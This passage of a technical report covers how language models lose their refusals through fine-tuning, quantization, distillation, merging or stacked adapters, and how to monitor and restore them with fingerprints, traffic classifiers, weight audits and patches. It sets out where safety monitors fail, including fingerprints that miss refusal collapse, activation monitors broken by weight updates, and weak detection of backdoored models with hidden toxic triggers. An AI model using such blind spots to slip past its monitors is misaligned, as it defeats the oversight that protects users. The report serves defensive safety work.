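The index is also a weak way to save on testing. To calculate it for a new model, a team has to collect refusals, normally by sending the model harmful requests, and it could then count how many of the replies are refusals. The wording of refusals might be more useful in live traffic, where the product in the example above refuses about 5,000 requests a day. A change in their typical opening might be noticeable even if the number of refusals stayed the same. Kadadekar did not test this, and most of those refusals would be of harmless requests.

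### Fingerprints that show a model has changed

Other methods test only whether the model has changed, not whether it is still safe. They record a fingerprint of its output and compare later output with it. Some need very little text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) can detect a single step of fine-tuning from a one-token prompt and the probabilities reported for a one-token reply, but only some services report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) works on services that return only text. It lists fine-tuning, adapters, quantization, distillation and new system prompts among the changes such methods are meant to catch.

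A fingerprint can help distinguish a real change in a model from chance variation in its output. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote correctly one day and with a safety flaw the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change in the service as the cause, but a model that picks its words partly at random could also produce that result.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, check a service against a trusted copy of the model. They send a prompt, collect the reply and run the same text through their own copy. For each token, their Token-DiFR score is

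δ = (score of the copy's preferred token) − (score of the token the service returned)

If the copy and the service choose the same word, δ is zero. If the copy's top choice is "Paris", with a score of 18.0, and the service chose a word that the copy scores at 17.6, δ is 0.4. When the service picks words partly at random, the copy and the service must start from the same random seed, and the method adds the same random numbers to the scores before comparing them.

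Averaging over many tokens reveals small differences in a model's weights or software. Token-DiFR separated a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or about a page of text. For the hardest of the three models tested, perfect separation with at most 1% false alarms took about 1,000 tokens. Detecting 8-bit compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

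In November 2025 the team used the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public, sending each one 2,000 prompts with randomness turned off. Groq's output was close to that of the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit format it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. The researchers found from the replies that Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older chat layout with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.

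Karvonen and colleagues say that using a different chat layout may be benign. That may be true for general quality, but it is less clear for refusals, because the layout used in training and testing made a large difference to them in the distillation experiments. A customer who found a different layout would have good reason to test the service with harmful requests, but would not yet have evidence that it was unsafe.

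Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, apply a similar idea to 78 public services from 33 providers. Once a week they send 1,024 fixed prompts to each service and compare its output probabilities P with those of a reference version R:

F = 100 × (1 − KL(P, R) / Z)

KL is a two-way measure of how much the probabilities differ, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. A service counts as faithful if it scores at least 99.5, drifted between 95 and 99.5, and quantized or modified below 95. Among 19 services running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, the 13 that used 16-bit weights averaged 99.7. The six 8-bit services averaged 92.1 and scored 5.5 points lower on a mathematics test.

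All six of those services averaged well into the "modified" range, yet 8-bit rounding rarely weakens refusals, so many fingerprint alarms will be unrelated to safety. Fingerprinting can also miss a real loss of safeguards. If ten of the 1,024 prompts were harmful and the model began to comply with all ten, the change would affect less than 1% of the comparison. A fingerprint made from harmless prompts might barely change while refusals collapsed, especially if the refusals had narrow margins.

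Fingerprints are therefore most useful for detecting unannounced changes, such as when a supplier updates the model or a server loads the wrong adapter. A planned change will alter the fingerprint anyway, so the team has to record a new one. Token-DiFR also requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it, although the company that owns the model can.

### Classifiers on live traffic

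Probes cover only the requests that testers thought of. A classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe, can check real users' requests and the model's answers. If the product already has an output filter, a rise in the number of answers it blocks can signal the loss, because a model that refuses less will produce more answers that the filter blocks.

Whether anyone notices the change depends on the classifier's false-alarm rate. In the example with a million daily requests, harmful answers rise from 2 to 40 a day. If the classifier catches 90% of them, the number it correctly flags rises from about 2 to 36 a day.

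| Harmless replies flagged by mistake | Flags per day before | Flags per day after | Typical daily variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,002 | 1,036 | 32 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 102 | 136 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12 | 46 | 3 |

If a classifier wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, the rise in flagged replies would be about the size of an ordinary day's variation. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the rise would stand out clearly. A team can reduce false alarms by counting only cases where one classifier flags the request and another flags the answer. The reduction is smaller than multiplying the two classifiers' false alarm rates would suggest, because a harmless question about poisons tends to get an answer that also looks suspicious.

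*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests whether software can detect a change in the kind of text coming into these classifiers. Across four classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, the software detected 91.5% of the shifts and raised false alarms in 5.6% of the control runs. Those figures don't measure how often the classifiers miss harmful answers, and neither does most of the published work on monitoring them.

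A classifier may also have learned to flag different things from those that the company forbids. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) estimates how likely each of the classifier's verdicts is to match the company's written policy, and raises an alarm when low estimates become more common than usual. It does this with a cumulative sum, a standard tool from factory quality control. In its simplest form,

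Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

where xₜ is today's reading and k is a little above the normal level. The alarm sounds when C passes a limit. Small excesses that would mean nothing on one day add up if they continue, while a good day brings the total back towards zero. The study tested the method on one classifier, with artificial shifts into ten new categories of harm.

The same sum works for a daily probe set. Suppose k is 7, the limit is 8, and the 200 probes produce 9, 11 and 10 failures on three successive days. No day reaches the threshold of 12, but C goes from 2 to 6 to 9, so the alarm sounds on the third day. The sum would catch many of the small losses that a single day's count misses.

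Some classifiers read the model's internal activations instead of its text. They take little compute to run but depend on one version of the weights. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that such monitors often stay frozen when the model changes, and tests them under 12 kinds of update. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studies safety classifiers with the same dependence by adding artificial drift to the internal representations they read. A company that relies on such a monitor should recheck it after every change to the weights, because a single update could weaken both the model's refusals and the monitor.

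### Auditing the weights

An auditor with access to a model's weights can check them for signs of damage without prompting the model. The best results so far come from TRACE, the method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The method starts by fine-tuning copies of a model for three purposes: to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, and to do ordinary harmless work. It then averages the weight changes within each group. The first group gives a typical "harmful" change, μ_C, and the other two together give a "non-harmful" change, μ_N.

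For an unknown checkpoint, they find the mixture of these two that comes closest to its actual weight change:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with neither γ below zero

and then calculate

score = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

The score is near 1 when the change looks like harmful training and near 0 when it doesn't. The team trained 760 checkpoints from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, varying the share of harmful examples in the data from 0% to 100%. The scores ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly by that share, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992. Even when only 5% of the examples were harmful, the method distinguished the resulting checkpoints from harmlessly fine-tuned ones nearly every time. Checkpoints with higher scores also tended to give more harmful answers under attack.

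This may not carry over to accidental loss. TRACE's reference examples of safe changes include harmless training. A model that lost its refusals through fine-tuning on Alpaca would have a weight change typical of harmless training, so it could easily get a low score. Bao and colleagues did not test such a case separately, but another of their experiments shows that the method can fail on an unfamiliar kind of change. It scored 0.232 at finding models with a hidden trigger for toxic replies, where guessing would score 0.5. The score rose to 0.721 after the team added examples of such models to the references. Someone could similarly add references for harmless training that weakened refusals, but it is unknown whether these would differ enough from references for harmless training that preserved them.

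Readings of a model's activations are good at showing that training has happened but poor at showing that it did harm. Kaplan used one that tracks a tendency to seek power. Fine-tuning Qwen on correct advice caused a shift in this reading about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful answers, although the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse on the self-interest questions. The sensitivity score in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* didn't clearly flag the damaging Alpaca run either.

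### A monitoring schedule

Monitoring should rely mainly on direct probes, because they measure the loss itself. A team can use the signals that are easier to collect to decide when to run more probes. The schedule below is a proposal, with thresholds for a model that normally fails about 4 of 200 harmful probes.

| When | What to run | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change to the weights, adapters, precision, chat layout, system prompt or serving software goes live | The paired release test from the previous section, with reasoning on and off and in customers' languages | If it fails, keep the old version |
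| As soon as the change is live | A new fingerprint and a recheck of any monitor that reads activations | Use these as the new baseline |
| Every day | 200 harmful probes, through the product and straight to the model | At 12 failures, repeat with 200 new requests, and roll back if the result is 12 or more again. At 30, roll back first and investigate afterwards |
| Every day | The fingerprint, the number of filter blocks and the total number of refusals | If any of them changes without explanation, run the full release test that day |
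| Every week | Replace some of the probes, and have people read a sample of the replies | Correct the scoring and the thresholds |

A threshold based on an average is too lenient for the most dangerous subjects. If the model gives a useful answer to even one probe about mass-casualty weapons that it has always refused, a person should review the answer the same day. The team should also send some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as in the release test.

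A rollback should restore the whole earlier setup, including the adapter, the chat layout and the system prompt, since a change to any of these could have caused the loss. This is possible only if the company has kept that setup ready to run. A customer of a closed model can't restore old weights, but may be able to switch to an earlier dated version or add a filter.

The methods suit the five routes differently.

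| Method | Fine-tuning | Quantization | Distillation | Merging | Stacked adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful probes | Measured the loss | Measured the loss | Measured the loss | Measured the loss | Should work, but each combination needs its own run |
| RTSI | Untested | Caught 10 of 10 in the data used to build it | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Fingerprints | Detect one training step | Detect 4-bit weights | Show that a student has replaced its teacher | Should show the change | Should show a wrong or missing adapter |
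| Classifiers on traffic | Should work | Should work | Should work | Should work | Should work |
| TRACE | Detects harmful training, may miss harmless | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Traffic classifiers have the same entry throughout because they process only the text, regardless of what caused the loss. Stacked adapters are the hardest case for probes because there are so many combinations. A service can at least probe the combinations in use that day, starting with the most popular.

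No published field trial seems to show any of these methods catching an accidental loss of refusals in a live product. Fingerprinting has the best record on real services, but both surveys looked for changes in the model and neither reported on refusals. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately in two small models and did not test updates by a provider. No trial has tested the thresholds for rolling back either. A company could test the methods and thresholds without exposing any customers. It could copy its service, swap in a checkpoint that it knows has lost refusals, replay a few weeks of recorded traffic, and see which alarm goes off first.

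## Can lost refusals be prevented or restored?

Rolling back to the old version restores the refusals but loses the improvements the team wanted. To keep both, researchers have tried protecting refusals during training or quantization, and repairing the model afterwards. Most of these methods greatly reduce harmful compliance in published tests. Their side effects are harder to judge, because a model that refused every request would also get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful ones.

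### Adding refusals to the training data

In replay, a team mixes examples of the model's earlier training into the new data, so that fine-tuning has a reason to keep the refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried this when they taught models three tasks in a row. To each task's 5,000 examples they added 350 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that looked harmful. Training then minimised

L = L_task + β × L_replies + α × L_match

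where L_replies is low when the model reproduces a prewritten refusal or answer, and L_match is low when its logits on the added requests match the original model's. The team tested each term separately. The table shows average changes from the original Mistral 7B, in percentage points.

| Replay method | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten replies | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Matching the original model | −5.4 | +5.1 |

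The original Mistral complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests, and prewritten replies reduced this to about 1%. But the model also refused far more of the harmless requests in a difficult over-refusal test, even though the added data included harmless requests with proper answers. Matching kept the model close to its original behavior, so Mistral kept its weak refusals. Llama 3 8B showed the same contrast.

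Using both terms caused less over-refusal than using prewritten replies alone. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar, so testing only on those tasks would not have revealed that the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

### Limiting what training can change

Adapters and small early updates already limit the damage, as earlier sections described. Guo and colleagues also tested adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM). In simplified form, each update is

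θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε)

where ε is a small step in the direction that raises the training error fastest. The method therefore favours weights that still work when something shifts them slightly. After 100 harmless examples, Qwen 2.5 complied with 32.7% of harmful requests under ASAM and 63.6% under ordinary full training. After 5,000 examples the advantage had gone, with rates of 60.3% and 57.9%.

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, protects refusals more directly. It freezes the model's weights and trains small edits to its activations. Before training, the researchers find a few directions in each edited layer that are associated with refusal. If δ is an edit and P picks out the part of it that lies along those directions, training minimises

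L_task + λ‖Pδ‖²

averaged over the training text. A larger λ makes it more costly to disturb the refusal directions. The table compares RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B after harmless training. Each range covers three lists of harmful requests.

| Training data | Compliance, LoRA | Compliance, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
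| School mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The protection lowered task accuracy by about two points. The penalty itself seems to reduce harmful compliance, which was 41% with λ at zero and 12% with λ at 0.1 in a separate comparison.

The benefit looks smaller on the paper's harm rating. For AdvBench replies after the mathematics training, RefusalGuard reduced the share with the highest or nearly the highest rating from 42% to 24%. Only 3.5% of the replies with RefusalGuard counted as compliance, so at least a fifth must have counted as safe on that measure but seriously harmful on the harm rating. Asif and Amiri did not test over-refusal.

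The replay experiments also suggest that a model can keep refusing harmful requests without keeping its original refusal directions, though holding them fixed may also protect refusals. Prewritten replies turned Mistral's refusal direction further than matching did, but they lowered harmful compliance much more.

### Choosing safer training examples

Guo and colleagues could not protect refusals by choosing the examples with the least gradient conflict. Wang and colleagues, who had tracked how Qwen3-8B's weights drifted during fine-tuning, had more success with a different score. They first trained one copy of a model to prefer safe answers and another to give harmful ones, which produced two reference directions, V_safe and V_harm, for each weight matrix. For a training example z, let u(z) be the change that one training step would make to a matrix, scaled to length 1. Then

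risk(z) = Σ [u(z) · V_harm − u(z) · V_safe]

summed over the matrices. The researchers ranked the Dolly examples by risk and trained separate adapters on five groups of 1,000. The table shows the resulting harmful compliance.

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.82% | 57.27% | 37.45% | 5.27% | 4.73% |
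| Llama 2 7B | 45.27% | 14.73% | 5.45% | 2.55% | 0.36% |

An older gradient-based method ranked the same data poorly. On Qwen, the group it rated riskiest led to 3.45% compliance, while the group it rated safest led to 15.64%. This suggests that the earlier failures may have come from the scores as well as from Guo and colleagues' harsh training settings.

Scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen also worked for the 32-billion-parameter version, which complied 28.91% of the time after training on the riskiest group and 2% after training on the safest. A team could therefore screen its data on a small model. It would need a copy of the model trained on harmful answers to calculate the scores. It would also have to check that the low-risk examples teach the task as well as the discarded ones.

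### Training without the safety prompt

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt, then adding one at deployment. A safety prompt is a standing instruction to be careful and to refuse harmful requests. If it appears throughout the training data, the model may learn to answer directly even when the prompt is present, so adding it only at deployment should preserve more of its effect.

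The distillation experiments by Budathoki and colleagues fit this explanation, because the Gemma student trained on plain text lost more refusals in plain text than in the chat layout. The advice takes almost no effort to follow, but the protection depends on the prompt, so anyone who runs the weights without that prompt gets a model with weakened refusals.

### Protecting refusals during quantization

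Wee and colleagues' 2025 method adds a contrastive loss to the usual reconstruction error. The contrastive loss pulls the quantized model towards the chat model and pushes it away from the base model. Errors that make the quantized model behave more like the base model therefore raise the total loss more than other errors of the same size. The method doesn't need harmful calibration data, but it needs the base model's weights.

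Q-resafe, from Chen and colleagues, repairs a model's safeguards after quantization. It uses the original model to generate examples of preferred replies, then trains the quantized model on them, changing only the weights that seem most important for safety. *Q-realign* (2026) restores refusals during quantization in a model that fine-tuning has already damaged. Both papers report large improvements in safety with little loss of usefulness.

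Several standard formats barely changed refusals in the tests described earlier, so many teams may not need a special method. Trying and testing another standard format first is simpler.

### Repair with a few examples

A few refusal examples can restore a model's score on a harmful-request test. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama and Qwen models that had received extra refusal training and then lost their refusals through fine-tuning on harmless data. For models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, 10 refusal examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%, and for models fine-tuned on 5,000, it took 50. With their settings, repairing a model with 10 examples would take about ten training updates.

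The repair harmed some skills. After the longer fine-tuning, MMLU scores rose slightly in all eight repaired models, but BoolQ scores fell by 10.6 points in one Llama model and 13.0 in one Qwen model. The repair also did not undo the general damage from fine-tuning. One Llama model's MMLU score rose only from 27.6 to 28.1, still close to what guessing would produce.

Starting every reply with "I'm sorry" also reduced harmful compliance, without further training. The rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with about 10,000 extra refusal examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. But the apology would be out of place in ordinary replies, so a product would need a filter to detect harmful requests and add the opening only to those replies.

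A score of 0% on one list doesn't show that a model is safe in use, because other requests may be harder. Before any damage, the Llama model with 10,000 extra examples also scored 0%, yet it gave some unsafe replies to StrongREJECT requests. It scored 64.2 on a safety test based on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, where higher is safer. A repair that returned the model to this state would score 0% on the first list, but the model would still give some unsafe replies to other requests.

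Guo and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so the repaired models may also refuse harmless requests. Because these models had already received extra refusal training, an ordinary chat model might need more than ten examples.

### Patching the weights

Han and Takahashi repair models without any training. Their Safety Direction Adapter starts from the original chat model and finds the direction v that separates its activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. It then changes certain weight matrices W by

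ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

If a matrix's output has strength c along v, the patched output has strength (1 + λ)c, so λ = 0.2 makes whatever remains of the signal 20% stronger. Finding the direction v takes a minute or two for a small model, and the same patch fits every model derived from it. An engineer can load or remove the patch like any other adapter.

The table shows the average effect on public derivatives, in points out of 100. The researchers used λ = 0.4 for the two larger models.

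| Original model | Derivatives | Safety | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4 | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

For the two larger models, over-refusal rose more than safety improved. The zero drop in general score for the smallest Llama models is weak evidence that the patch is harmless, because that score averaged only 7.3 out of 100 and had little room to fall.

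The side effects depend partly on which harmless prompts the researchers use to find v. The patch lowered one Llama derivative's acceptance rate for harmless requests by 4.8 points when those prompts came from the over-refusal and ability tests, but raised it by 1.2 points when they were ordinary Alpaca instructions.

The safety gains are uncertain too. The three judge models all gave the same verdict on only 22.4% of replies, and an average gain could become a loss when scored by a single judge. Some verdicts changed even though the replies began almost exactly as before.

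Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, try to reduce over-refusal by making a similar patch more selective. Their method, SPECTRA, uses

ΔW = αr(rᵀΠW)

where r is the original model's refusal direction and Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful prompts. Harmless prompts should activate that part less, so the patch should affect them less.

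The researchers tested the patch on five public medical, legal and financial models. A financial model based on Gemma 2 complied with 71.8% of harmful financial requests before the patch and 7.0% after it, while its BoolQ score fell from 91 to 86. For a medical model based on Llama 2, compliance with harmful medical requests fell from 28.8% to 11.6%. Across the five models, refusals of harmless requests changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points. But those requests were ordinary Alpaca instructions, which few models refuse, so the test was much easier than one using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The researchers also tuned the patch separately for each model.

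A reusable patch can also be a trained adapter. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) made one for each of five models and used a few examples to adjust its strength for each task. Harmful compliance fell by an average of 11.48 points, and task accuracy barely changed. For Llama 3 8B, compliance fell by only 2.8 to 7.7 points. Qwen2.5 7B trained on film reviews still complied with 33% to 37% of harmful requests on three lists after the repair. On two of those lists, the original model had complied at about the same rate.

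### Merging a model with its original

Merging a fine-tuned model with the one it came from undoes part of the fine-tuning, because the merge keeps only a share λ of every weight change. In the earlier hypothetical example, fine-tuning lowered the refusal margin from 2 to −1. If the margin changes in proportion to λ, it is 2 − 3λ, and the model refuses again once λ is below two thirds. If task accuracy also changes in proportion to λ, the team can keep nearly two thirds of the accuracy gain. In a real model, the margin and accuracy may not change proportionally, so the team would have to test several values of λ.

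Two related methods had very different effects on over-refusal. RESTA adds to a model the difference between a chat model and a copy with weakened refusals. Han and Takahashi found that it raised the safety of their eight Llama derivatives by 5.9 points and their acceptance of harmless requests by 1.6, but lowered general ability by 0.5. SafeMERGE blends in a safer model only at selected layers. In Chhabra and colleagues' test, it raised the five models' refusal rates on ordinary instructions by 11.2 to 19.1 points.

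### Why a cheap repair can still come too late

A repair that takes ten training steps helps only if someone has tested the model and found that it needs one. The insurance company described earlier would have no reason to order a repair, because its dashboard showed an improvement. Repairing a checkpoint also doesn't fix the copies that other people have already downloaded.

Applying a patch to every model by default would sometimes make things worse. The Safety Direction Adapter lowered the overall score, which averages safety, resistance to cyber misuse, over-refusal and general ability, for three of the eight small Llama derivatives. A patch is also another weight change, so it needs the same release test as any stacked adapter.

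Quantizing a model, which rounds its weights to fewer bits, can erase newly trained refusals. A team that quantizes a model after restoring its refusals should therefore test the final version.

Researchers have tested most of these methods against only one cause of lost refusals. They tested replay, RefusalGuard and risk scores on fine-tuning, the contrastive loss and Q-resafe on quantization, and Q-realign on a combination of the two. There is much less evidence on repairing models that lost refusals through distillation, merging or stacked adapters.

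### Safeguards that don't depend on refusals

An external filter keeps working when the model's weights change, as long as it still detects the harmful answers. It adds over-refusals of its own, because every false alarm blocks a good answer. Teams can adjust or replace a filter without retraining the model.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of pretraining, so that the model has less to reveal if it stops refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

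That is a much harsher test than accidental loss. Fine-tuning on insurance claims can weaken a model's refusals, but it can't teach the model virology, and neither can rounding the weights. Distillation or merging might pass on some of the missing knowledge if the teacher or second model learned from unfiltered data.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove specialised material on pathogens and keep most of biology, but a model that writes good software needs much of the knowledge that a cyberattack requires. Fraud and harassment need hardly any special knowledge, so a product still depends on refusals and runtime filters to prevent them. Only the original developer can filter the pretraining data, and only before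 pretraining, whereas a company that adapts someone else's model can add a runtime filter at any time.
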